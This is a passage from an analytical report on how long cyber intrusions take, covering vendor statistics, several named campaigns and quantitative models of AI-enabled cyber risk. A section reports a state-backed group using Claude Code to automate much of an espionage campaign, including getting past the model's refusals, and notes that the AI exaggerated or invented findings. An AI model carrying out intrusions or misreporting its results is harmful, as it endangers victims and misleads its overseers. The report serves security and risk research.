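Missing logs cause many of the gaps. Some firewalls in the Sophos cases kept records for seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. If the surviving records begin after the intruder arrived, the measured dwell time is too short. This affects the longest intrusions most. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs, but its cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that intruders install on network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days.

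CrowdStrike (2026) relies on its analysts and its "threat hunters", who look for signs of intruders. The four companies cover different victims and slightly different periods.

| Company | Evidence | Period | Coverage | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Over 500,000 hours of investigations | 2025 | Targeted attacks in more than 16 industries | Incident response, red-team exercises and Google's security products |
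| Palo Alto Networks | Over 750 cases | October 2024 to September 2025 | Organisations of all sizes, increasingly large ones | Security software and response contracts |
| Sophos | 661 cases | November 2024 to October 2025 | 84% of clients have fewer than 1,000 staff | Network monitoring and incident response |
| CrowdStrike | Observations by its own staff | 2025 | More than 280 named attacker groups | Security software |

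All four sell protection against the attacks they count, so they benefit when attacks look fast and hard to stop.

### Dwell time

Mandiant's global median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but individual cases vary widely. The breakdown below comes from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. This Zhang is not the Cybench researcher.

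| Dwell time | Share of Mandiant's 2025 cases |
|---|---|
| Up to a week | 42% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 27% |
| 6 months to a year | 6% |
| More than a year | 6% |

About three in five real intrusions lasted weeks or months, as people often say they do. In the rest, somebody discovered the intruder within a week.

The 14-day median describes both main kinds of intruder poorly. Extortionists look for a quick payoff, while spies try to keep their access for as long as it produces information. Mandiant found the same 122-day median for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get remote jobs.

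The overall median can change when the proportion of espionage intrusions changes, even if espionage and other intrusions each last as long as before. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the attackers Mandiant observed in 2024 to 16% in 2025. Suppose that espionage made up the same shares of cases, that espionage intrusions had a median of 122 days and all others a median of 9.5 days, and that the log-spread was 1.5 in both groups. The overall median would then be 11 days in 2024 and 13 in 2025, so the larger share of espionage would explain two of the three extra days, before counting any North Korean workers. Mandiant also attributes the rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers.

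### Breakout time and hand-offs between groups

Breakout time is the time from an attacker's first foothold to movement onto another machine. CrowdStrike reports that the average for criminal intrusions fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest in 2025 took 27 seconds. The average fell by 40%, which the company describes as a 65% increase in speed. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) puts the average in the company's 2018 report at 1 hour 58 minutes.

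The average breakout time leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine, including those defenders stopped first. Suppose three intruders would need 10, 30 and 90 minutes to break out, for an average of 43. If defenders learn to stop anyone still on the first machine after an hour, the average falls to 20 minutes, even though no attacker has become faster.

The company is now moving away from the measure. Columbus reports that the company's president told a conference in September 2026 that there was "no gap left to measure", and that its executives had not agreed on a replacement. Its intrusion counts have also become harder to compare from year to year. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) explains that the company's August threat-hunting report includes automated attacks, while earlier editions counted only attacks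 with a person at the keyboard.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

That reduction of more than 1,300 times comes from a change in how the two groups cooperate, not from anyone working that much faster. The first group used to sell its access on an underground market. Now it often works directly with the second group and installs that group's tools during the break-in, so the hand-off is almost automatic and the second group can start whenever it likes. The 22 seconds exclude the time the groups spent reaching an agreement and preparing the tools.

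### Time to data theft

In Palo Alto Networks' cases, the median time from entry to confirmed data theft was two days. The fastest 25% of cases took 72 minutes or less, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. The company describes this as a fourfold increase in speed.

Its other figures changed much less. The share of intrusions that reached data theft within an hour rose only from 19% to 22%. Chance could easily produce that rise, even if the time to data theft was known for all 750 or so cases and the previous year had just as many.

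The cut-off for the fastest quarter fell so far because few thefts in 2024 took between one and five hours. Data theft occurred within one hour in 19% of intrusions and within 285 minutes in 25%, so a few more quick thefts are enough to move the cut-off by hours.

Sophos puts data theft at 79 hours after the start of an attack, but in one intrusion that CrowdStrike observed, data began leaving the network within four minutes of entry.

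Most of these cases date from before attackers used AI agents widely. Sophos could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its 2025 caseload, a fake video that the target reported. Microsoft, which also sells security products, concluded in October 2026 that AI had cut the time attackers take to steal data and to move through a network from days to minutes, as Coker (2026) reports in *Microsoft*. If that applied to most attacks, it would be a much larger change than any in the 2025 figures. It may describe only the attackers who use AI heavily, but their number is growing. Columbus reports that by October, CrowdStrike's threat hunters had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

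### Time to ransomware

Victims usually discover ransomware when it encrypts their files, so the dwell time in a ransomware case is roughly the time from entry to encryption. Among organisations that called Sophos for incident response, the median dwell time was five days overall and six days in cases without ransomware. The median for ransomware cases must therefore be five days or less. The median time to encryption would be somewhat longer, because defenders catch some attackers before they encrypt anything.

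Attackers probably spend part of that time waiting. They launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, when fewer people are likely to be watching. Their preference for those hours is weaker than that figure suggests, because attackers who launched at random times would still do so outside business hours 70% of the time, if business hours run from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays.

Attackers seek wider control much sooner than they steal data. In the Sophos cases, they first tried to reach Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on many Windows networks, after a median of 3.4 hours. A year earlier the median was 11 hours, according to SecurityBrief UK. An attacker who matched the Sophos figures would make this attempt within four hours and steal data on the fourth day. The time between could include searching, copying and waiting, but the two figures don't show how much of each.

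### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Time to exploit is the time from a software flaw's public disclosure, or the release of a patch, to an attacker's use of the flaw. Published figures range from less than zero to nearly a year. Rapid7, which sells tools for finding unpatched systems, reports an average of three days for high-severity flaws. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that China-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within a day after code demonstrating them was published.

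| Source | Time to exploit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean of about −7 days | Exploited flaws, relative to the patch |
| CrowdStrike | Within 24 hours | Critical flaws used by China-linked groups, after public demonstration code |
| Rapid7 | Average of 3 days | High-severity flaws |
| Sophos | Median of 322 days | Flaws used against its clients, after the advisory or patch |

The negative number means that exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch. Kutscher concludes that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The mean alone is not enough evidence for that, because a few very early cases can pull it below zero. For example, if attackers exploited nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth 88 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days.

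The Sophos figure is so much longer mainly because it measures how old a flaw was when an attacker used it against a particular client, and some clients had left flaws from as far back as 2008 unpatched. Mandiant's figure appears to measure how soon anyone exploits a new flaw. Sophos could identify the flaw in only 52 cases, and about 35 of those involved the same flaw in one company's firewalls. If Sophos counted each case separately, its median mostly reflects when criminals happened to use that flaw.

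Both figures can be right, because the most capable attackers may use a flaw before the software's maker knows about it, and others may still succeed with it a year later. Neither figure measures how much work it took to find the flaw or build an exploit for it. An attacker who gets in through a year-old flaw may have needed only a tool that someone else had published.

### How the record differs from the attacks

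Dwell time ends when someone discovers the attack, which may be long after the attacker has succeeded. In the Sophos cases, data theft typically happened 1.9 hours before anyone detected the attack. *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a similar finding from ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring. An attack with a short dwell time can therefore still be completely successful.

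Discovering an attacker does not necessarily remove them. Columbus reports that a Dutch non-profit attacked in September 2026 detected the attack in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain the attack. The dwell time was 19 minutes, but the attacker may have had about 28 hours to operate.

In ransomware cases, the attacker often decides when the dwell time ends, because demanding a ransom means contacting the victim. Mandiant found that victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. Spies have good reason to stay hidden, so long, stealthy intrusions are more likely to go unnoticed and never enter the statistics.

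These missing cases make intrusions look shorter than they are. If 50 intrusions last a week and 50 last a year, and investigators find all of the short ones but only half of the long ones, they will count 50 short intrusions and 25 long ones, so long intrusions will appear to make up a third of the total instead of half.

The organisations in the data are not a random sample of victims, because they all noticed something wrong and either could pay for help or already had a monitoring contract. Palo Alto Networks also gave extra weight to cases that revealed new trends. At Sophos, the median dwell time was two days for customers whose networks it already monitored and five for those that called its incident-response team. When Sophos first included the monitored customers in its report, the overall median fell from four days to two, according to SecurityBrief UK, a drop that the new sample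 could produce without any change in attackers' behaviour.

A year later the overall median had risen to three days, although the median for incident-response cases had fallen by 29%. A different mix of cases or slower detection among monitored customers could explain why the two moved in opposite directions. The mix may be changing again. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) links rising demand for investigators to attacks by AI agents. If more of the calls concern fast, automated attacks, median times will fall even if human attackers work no faster than before.

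Better detection also shortens dwell time, even if attackers don't change their behavior. Sophos credits its low median to both faster attackers and faster defenders, but the median doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What dwell time says about the work involved

The hours of skilled hacking in an intrusion cannot be inferred from its dwell time. Intrusions by North Korean IT workers and by spies both have a median dwell time of 122 days. An IT worker who holds a full-time job for that long might work about 700 hours, mostly on the employer's own tasks. A spy might work as little as the invented attacker in the first section, who worked for 24 hours over 120 days.

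Dwell time also leaves out work done before the intrusion. As Zhang points out, this preparation may leave few traces or none. In 42% of the Sophos cases, the attacker had working login details and investigators could not establish how the attacker got them. Someone else may have stolen them long before, in which case the attack's timeline would not include the hours the theft took. Some risk models use dwell time as a rough indicator of an attacker's patience, which is closer to what it measures.

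Short intervals are more informative because they limit how much work a lone attacker could have done. In a quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases, data theft came within 72 minutes of entry, so a lone attacker could have done at most 72 minutes of work in between. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 3.2 hours in the Lyptus study, so the length of the work after entry would not by itself put thefts like these beyond such a model. The preparation might still do so, and these quick thefts probably came disproportionately from poorly protected victims. Preventable security gaps contributed to more than 90% of the company's cases.

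A two-week intrusion could contain two hours of work or two hundred. Counting the attacker's commands would give a better estimate of the work involved. CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations told Columbus that people at a keyboard issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At 50 commands an hour, a person would need 30 hours to issue as many as an agent does in one. The agent's hour may be worth less than 30 hours of skilled labour, though, because it may waste many of its commands. Where logs survive, investigators could instead add up the hours in which an intruder was active. That total would be much closer to labour time than the number of days before somebody noticed the intrusion.

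## Case histories of long, short and AI-run intrusions

A median dwell time reduces hundreds of intrusions to one number, but the history of a single campaign can show how the attackers used that time. They spend part of it working and part of it waiting, either for somebody else to do something they need or for a better moment to act. In some campaigns they also stay in place for months or years because access itself is their goal.

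These categories are hard to separate after an intrusion, because investigators find dated traces of what attackers did but seldom learn how many hours the work took. Those hours are unknown for all four human campaigns below.

### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The dates below come from *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), a reconstruction by the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

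| Stage | Dates | Probable use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | May 2014 or earlier | Work |
| Entry | Between May 2014 and June 2015 | Short bursts of work, then waiting for an attempt to succeed |
| Spreading and studying the control systems | June to December 2015 | Work, with an unknown amount of waiting |
| Final preparations | Shortly before 23 December | Work |
| Blackout | 23 December, from about 3:30 p.m. | Work |

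Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) estimates that the campaign lasted 575 days, or about 19 months, from the likely entry to the blackout. Ukraine's deputy energy minister spoke of at least six months of preparation, as Polityuk (2016) reported in *Ukraine sees Russian hand in cyber attacks on power grid*. Six months was a minimum, so the longer figure could still be right.

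The longer figure is correct only if the attackers got in through an attempt in May 2014. If they instead got in through another round of attempts against electricity companies in March 2015, they were inside for about nine months. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) does not establish which attempt succeeded. The agency's team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not examine the technical evidence independently. All three electricity companies reported the same malware, and CISA suspected but did not confirm that it had provided the initial access.

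The attackers spent much of their time inside the networks learning, because they had to understand each company's control system well enough to operate it. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training organisation and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, rates long-term reconnaissance as the attackers' strongest capability, above their tools or technical expertise. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, the attackers also used their own machines to develop software for particular devices, work that would leave no trace in the victims' records.

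No published evidence shows when the attackers were ready. Booz Allen Hamilton considers one possible motive to be retaliation for a power cut in Crimea on 21 and 22 November, which happened after saboteurs damaged transmission lines. If that was the reason, the attackers may have already had the access they needed and waited until they had a use for it, or they may have rushed through the final preparations in a month.

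The attackers probably had other targets during the months they spent inside the electricity companies. Booz Allen Hamilton links the blackout to ten other attacks on Ukrainian organisations between May 2014 and January 2016, and says a single group was likely responsible. In an attack on television broadcasters, the group apparently broke in during May 2015 and destroyed data in late October.

The number of attackers is also unknown. CISA reports that "multiple external humans" operated the controls on the day, and that the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of one another. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of a Russian military intelligence unit (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020). The Moscow Times (2020) reports that the charges cover the December 2015 attack and several later ones. Some of the six may have had no part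 in the blackout, and other people who did may never have faced charges.

The public facts fit very different amounts of labour. Two people working one day a week for six months would have spent about 420 hours in total. Six people working full time for all 575 days would have spent about 19,700 hours, or 47 times as much.

The companies restored power within about six hours by sending engineers to operate the substations by hand, and they were still running the substations manually two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rate the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low because few of the country's customers lost power and the outages were short.

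### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Spies broke into the company and hid code in Orion updates, which gave them a possible way into the network of any customer that installed one. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021) that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none to anyone else.

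| Date | Event | Probable use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The spies gain access to SolarWinds and study its systems | Work and staying in place |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can alter an Orion release | Work |
| October 2019 to February 2020 | No public account of their activity | Unknown |
| 20 February 2020 | They begin inserting the hidden code | Work |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds distributes the altered updates | Waiting for customers, then work at selected ones |
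| June 2020 | They remove the code from SolarWinds' systems | Work to avoid discovery |
| June to December 2020 | The spying on selected customers remains undiscovered | Work and staying in place |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack | End of dwell time |

The measured length of the SolarWinds intrusion grew as the investigation went on. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, a dwell time of about 15 months. SolarWinds later reported that the spies had been inside for at least nine months before the October 2019 test, which raises the dwell time to at least 23 months. The company still did not know exactly when or how they had entered.

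Customers could not have received the hidden code until the altered updates came out in spring 2020, so any intrusion that began this way lasted at most nine months before the discovery in December. The dwell time in this campaign was therefore 23 months or at most nine, depending on which victim's network it refers to.

The spies also had to wait for customers to install the updates, but this took almost no labour. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, and SolarWinds estimates that the spies went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. Because the company's own distribution system delivered the updates, the spies could spend their working hours on the targets they wanted most.

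The attackers probably delayed partly out of caution. Kevin Mandia, whose security firm FireEye was among the victims and discovered the campaign, told the senators that the attackers seemed to care more about staying undetected than about completing a mission. He also described SolarWinds as one episode in an effort spanning decades. If so, January 2019 is the start of only one operation in a longer effort that has no clear beginning.

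The best-known estimate of how many people were involved comes from Smith, who said Microsoft had analysed the engineering steps it had seen and concluded that at least 1,000 skilled engineers had worked on the operation. Errata Security (2021), a blog by a veteran hacker and programmer, puts the number below 100. It argues that a large company needs about ten times the original effort to reproduce someone else's work because it has to match a fixed specification, whereas the hackers could build whatever suited them.

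The factor of ten comes from the blogger's experience in programming, hacking and selling start-ups, and nobody has measured it for this case. The correction is somewhat justified if Microsoft's engineers estimated how many people they would need to repeat the operation. But Smith told the senators that the company had asked how many engineers had actually worked on it, and that estimate would need no such correction. Microsoft did not explain its calculation to the committee, so both numbers are at best informed guesses.

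Even an exact headcount would not give the labour time, which also depends on how long each person worked. A hundred people working 1,800 hours each over a year would put in 180,000 hours, more than the 40,000 hours put in by a thousand people working one 40-hour week.

The blog's author thinks the spies used whatever lucky result each step produced, so repeating the same sequence against another target would be nearly impossible. If so, timing experts on an exact reproduction of a famous intrusion would overstate the work the original attackers did. The university study described earlier suggests that such timing could instead understate it, because people who know that a weakness exists avoid much of the search for it.

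The defenders' labour is better documented. FireEye assigned almost 100 people to its investigation, and they worked thousands of hours before finding the hidden code in what Mandia called the last place anyone would look.

### Five years inside American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that the company publicly described in May 2023. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, and was not mainly there to spy.

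Such a group breaks in mainly to stay in place. The intrusion took some work, especially early on. At one organisation in the water sector, the agencies traced the group's movement between systems over nine months. They also described the group returning to victims over several years to check and sometimes improve its access. They did not publish how many people were involved or how many hours they worked.

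A five-year intrusion could involve very little labour. If an intruder spent an hour a month checking on a network, they would work 60 hours over about 43,800 hours of elapsed time. That is a ratio of elapsed time to labour of 730 to one, compared with 120 to one in the invented example in the first section.

The five-year figure applies to only some of the victims, probably those where the group stayed longest. This kind of intrusion also has no natural end, because the attackers are preparing for an event that may never come.

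### Nine days at Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare handles payments and insurance claims for much of the American health system. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress in May 2024 that criminals had used stolen login details to enter Change Healthcare's systems on 12 February. He said they then spread through the network, took data, and launched ransomware nine days later, on 21 February. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million.

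Nine days limits how much work one person could have done. A lone attacker would have put in 72 hours after entry by working eight hours a day, or 216 by working around the clock. A team could have done more, and Witty's timeline does not show how much of the time the attackers spent working and how much they spent waiting. There is also no sign that the criminals wanted to stay once they had the data and could demand payment.

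The nine days also leave out work by other people. The attackers were affiliates of ALPHV, a group that supplied ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds, so they did not have to write their own. Somebody had also obtained the login details before 12 February. When criminals buy or borrow what they need, much of the labour behind an intrusion is done before it starts and contributes to many attacks.

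The attack disrupted payments to pharmacies, doctors and hospitals for weeks, and UnitedHealth later estimated that it had affected about 190 million people's data. The Ukrainian campaign did far less damage, leaving 225,000 customers without power for a few hours. Yet it may have lasted 60 times as long, and it probably took more skill because the attackers had to cause a physical effect through unfamiliar control systems.

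### The AI-run campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

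Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. People chose the targets, decided which stolen data to keep, and approved the main transitions, such as going from studying a network to attacking it.

| Part of the operation | AI running time | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness, getting in and exploring | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
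| Taking data from a database and sorting it | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

If the shorter human times go with the shorter AI times, people account for only 3% to 5% of the combined time in these examples, well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them. The rest of the human effort may have gone into choosing targets, setting up each campaign and getting past the model's refusals. People also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery.

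The AI hours measure how long the agents ran, not how long an expert would have needed, and several agents could work together on a target. If a person would have taken six times as long, as in the invented case in the first section, the two examples combined would represent 18 to 60 hours of labour. But the agents followed false leads that an expert might have avoided, so the true figure could be much lower.

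Eighteen hours would still be far beyond what the best models of the time could reliably do alone. AISI's results suggest a 50% horizon of roughly one to one and a half hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that autumn. The group's software narrowed the gap by dividing each operation into small tasks, recording the results and passing them on to the next stage, so Claude did not have to complete the operation as one long task. The human approvals provided a check between stages, and the group could tolerate failing against most of its targets.

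Anthropic does not give a start date for the campaign, so its length is unclear. After noticing the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them, but that is the length of the investigation, not the campaign. Individual operations continued over several days, and the software kept enough of a record to resume after interruptions. Evidence also suggests that the group passed lasting access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. If so, the hours of AI activity cover only the start of intrusions that people may have meant to continue for months.

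An earlier criminal campaign needed more human direction. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. The victims included health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies. In a later comparison, Anthropic said that people remained closely involved throughout and that the intrusions began with access the attacker already had, so any time Claude saved came after entry.

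### How much the AI company's account can support

Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November report for offering too little evidence, and the published text supports the complaint. The report does not name the victims or include technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. Anthropic based its estimate of the AI's share on the pace of activity, the volume of requests and patterns of use, but did not publish the data or explain how it turned them into a percentage.

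Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this account, because a model that can do the work of a team of hackers is an impressive product, and the report goes on to recommend AI for defence.

The report contains some answers to this criticism. Anthropic told the authorities about the campaign, notified affected organisations and shared information with others in the industry, so people outside the company could check parts of the account even though the public could not. It also reported that some of its model's output was made up and that most targets were not confirmed as breached, details that a company seeking only to promote itself would have had reason to omit.

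A larger problem is that Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so it would have missed people planning the operation, building the software or checking results elsewhere. Suppose the AI did 85% of the work Anthropic could see, and people did unseen work equal to a quarter of that visible work. The AI's true share would then be 68%. Counting requests could also exaggerate the AI's contribution if many of them were wasted.

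Public evidence about the human campaigns is weak. CISA relied on interviews for its account of the Ukrainian blackout, and Microsoft did not show how it arrived at its figure of 1,000 engineers. Anthropic could watch the AI agents at work, whereas investigators of the other campaigns had to reconstruct the attackers' activity from the traces they left. Anthropic's figures for AI running time are therefore more credible than its estimate of how much of the total effort the AI replaced.

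Anthropic has since described many more cases. A German research catalogue of malware labels its September 2026 misuse report with 37 groups and its November 2025 report with one. Not all misuse involves breaking into networks, so the increase does not measure the number of AI-run intrusions.

### Which stages got shorter

The human and AI-run campaigns had different targets and purposes, so dividing one group's times by the other's would not give a meaningful measure of speed-up. The stages of the campaigns still show where AI agents appear to save time.

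| Stage | Human campaigns | AI-run campaign of 2025 | Likely change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Largely undocumented | Agents study many targets at once; time spent building the software unknown | Less human work per target |
| Entry | Up to 13 months of possible entry dates in Ukraine | Part of a sequence lasting 1 to 4 hours | Shorter when a usable weakness exists |
| Spreading | About six months in Ukraine, nine months at one Volt Typhoon victim | Mostly done by agents, but no duration given | Probably shorter |
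| Sorting stolen data | Undocumented | Part of a sequence lasting 2 to 6 hours | Much less human work |
| Waiting for others | Months at SolarWinds | Minutes for the attackers' own approvals | Little change where victims set the pace |
| Staying in place | At least five years for some Volt Typhoon victims | Apparently handed to other teams | No sign of shortening |

The evidence for a change is strongest for sorting stolen data, which many copies of an AI system can divide among themselves. In Anthropic's example, the agent extracted the data, sorted it by value and wrote a summary, while a person spent no more than 20 minutes reviewing it.

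The agents were not especially fast at breaking in and taking the first steps inside. In the fastest quarter of Palo Alto Networks' cases, attackers stole data within 72 minutes of entry, and most of those attackers were probably not using AI agents. An agent that needs four hours to break in and explore is no faster than a skilled criminal who picks an easy victim. The main difference was that each attempt by an agent took little of a person's time.

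Nothing in the AI-run campaign resembles the last part of the Ukrainian attack, when several people operated unfamiliar equipment at three companies almost simultaneously. AI agents could in principle replace some of those people, since many copies can act at once. But the agents would still have needed to learn how each control system worked, and the attackers may have spent some of the six months watching how the companies used those systems.

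### Many targets at once

When people attack targets one after another, each additional target makes the campaign longer. With AI agents, the limit can become the time people need to review the agents' work. If each target required both of the operations in Anthropic's examples, it would take 3 to 10 hours of AI time and 7 to 30 minutes of human time.

Thirty targets would take 90 to 300 hours of AI time in total. That is about 4 to 13 days of nonstop work if the targets are run one after another, but it could take as little as 3 to 10 hours if they are all run at once. One reviewer would need 3.5 to 15 hours to approve everything, so one person can keep pace with about 20 to 25 targets, and more would create a queue without a second reviewer. The load was lighter in the real campaign because most targets did not get as far as the second operation.

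Attacking many targets also makes a low success rate acceptable. If the handful of confirmed intrusions was four, the group succeeded against 13% of its targets. At that rate, 30 independent attempts have about a 99% chance of producing at least one success. On the horizon curves from the first section, a system succeeds 13% of the time on tasks five to nine times as long as its 50% horizon. An attacker who would accept any one of 30 victims can therefore get results from work that the system usually fails to complete, though one who needs a particular victim cannot rely on this.

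These attempts are not truly independent, though, and the successes were probably concentrated among the easier targets.

The campaign's length then depends on which event ends it. Suppose that intrusions against 30 organisations all start on the same day and would all eventually succeed, with a median time to success of 10 days and the log-spread of 1 used earlier for competition teams. The first would typically succeed after about 1.3 days and the last after about 77. Adding targets shortens the time to the first success without making any individual intrusion faster, just as the first solve time in a competition falls when more teams enter.

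Human groups had already run campaigns like this. The group behind the Ukrainian blackout had targets in several industries, and the SolarWinds spies could choose from thousands of possible victims. They had to limit how many they pursued, partly because each one took skilled people's time. In Anthropic's two examples, that time had fallen to between 7 and 30 minutes.

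## Risk models, attacker tiers and thresholds that use time

The length of an attack is a poor guide to its harm, as the attacks on Change Healthcare and Ukraine's power companies illustrate. Researchers have still used time to measure security since the 1990s, and some now use solve times to estimate how much damage criminals with AI could do.

### Time to compromise

Time to compromise is how long a system lasts before an attacker breaks in. It resembles the time to failure that engineers record for machines, and a longer time suggests a more secure system.

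In *Security intrusion process* (1997), Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson describe an experiment in which they invited undergraduates to attack a network of computers and recorded what the students did. They concluded that attackers go through three phases. In the first, attackers are still learning and succeed mostly by luck. In the second, they try standard methods, which work much more often. In the third, they have run out of standard methods and have to invent new ones, and successes become rare again. In the companion paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), the times between break-ins during the second phase fitted an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of success in the next hour stays the same however long the attacker has been trying.

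In 2006, McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory calculated the expected time to compromise a system from the attacker's skill and the number of known weaknesses in the system. The time is short if the attacker already has a working tool, longer if they must build one for a known weakness, and longest if they must find a new weakness.

Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) tested the exponential assumption on intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A lognormal distribution, the shape assumed earlier for competition teams, fitted the times between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one. A Pareto distribution, which allows for many more very long times, was the better fit for the time to a computer's first intrusion.

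The choice of distribution matters most for the computers that go longest without an intrusion. Suppose half of all computers suffer their first intrusion within 30 days. About one in 4,600 would go a year without one under an exponential distribution, compared with one in 24 under a Pareto distribution with the same median and a minimum of 15 days.

These studies also timed different things. The students were working on an attack, so their times are close to labour time. Holm's times include days when nobody was attacking, so they depend on how often attackers turn up as well as on how hard the computer is to break into.

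### From solve times to a chance of success

Recent risk models start with the hardest test an AI system can pass. Experts then estimate how much a system that can pass it would help a criminal.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with five Cybench challenges whose first solve times ranged from 7 to 330 minutes. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk. They described a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company and now needs working malware. For each challenge, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that challenge was the hardest its AI system could solve. The experts started from a 25% chance without AI, a figure professional forecasters had supplied for another study.

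The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. Their average for the 7-minute challenge was about 28%. Since 330 minutes is 5.6 doublings of 7 minutes, each doubling of solve time added between two and seven percentage points on average.

The researchers had divided the experts into two groups, and much of that range comes from a disagreement between them. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI system that can solve complex problems would help them a great deal. The other thought that malware development involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles do not test. More Cybench results would not resolve this disagreement, because both groups had seen the same results.

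Experts did not always raise their estimates when solve times were longer. One lowered an estimate from 45% to 40% when moving from a 42-minute challenge to a 123-minute one, because the longer challenge seemed more tedious but less creative. Participants also asked how long the criminals had to finish the malware, which the scenario did not specify. AI might matter much more to a group with a week than to one with a year.

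The study was a small pilot. Seven experts completed all the estimates, and Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts spent 15 minutes on each challenge and saw the challenges in order of difficulty, which some felt had raised their estimates. Claude Mythos Preview has since solved every Cybench challenge Anthropic gave it, so the leading models are now at or near the top of this scale.

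### From a chance of success to annual damage

Creating malware is only one step in an attack. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine complete scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model has the same basic form:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

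The worked example is ransomware attacks by groups of about ten criminals on companies with 75 to 250 employees. These are the estimates without AI.

| Factor | Estimate | How the researchers arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | Started with 700 users of rented ransomware and multiplied by the assumed shares that fit the scenario |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | Chose a value between three calculations that gave 150, 350 and 400 |
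| Chance of success | 6.4% | Multiplied estimates for each stage of the attack |
| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | Adjusted survey figures for ransoms and recovery costs |

Multiplying these gives about $102 million a year. Each factor also has a low and a high estimate. With the chance of success held at 6.4%, the low estimates together give less than $2 million, and the high ones give $2.4 billion. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so this range exaggerates the uncertainty, but it shows how much the result depends on judgement.

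Labour time affects the risk estimate through the number of attempts. The researchers assumed that a completed attack takes ten person-days, and that half of all attempts fail after one day, a quarter fail after five, and the remaining quarter take the full ten days and may succeed. The average attempt then takes 4.25 person-days. At a success rate of 6.4%, a group would work about 66 person-days for each success, more than six times as long as the successful attack itself takes.

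The figure of 350 attempts came from records of past attacks, which suggested three or four successes per criminal per year, and an assumed success rate of 10%. A group of ten would then succeed 30 to 40 times a year, but the final calculation uses about 13 successes. Using 30 to 40 instead would raise the annual damage to between $240 million and $320 million.

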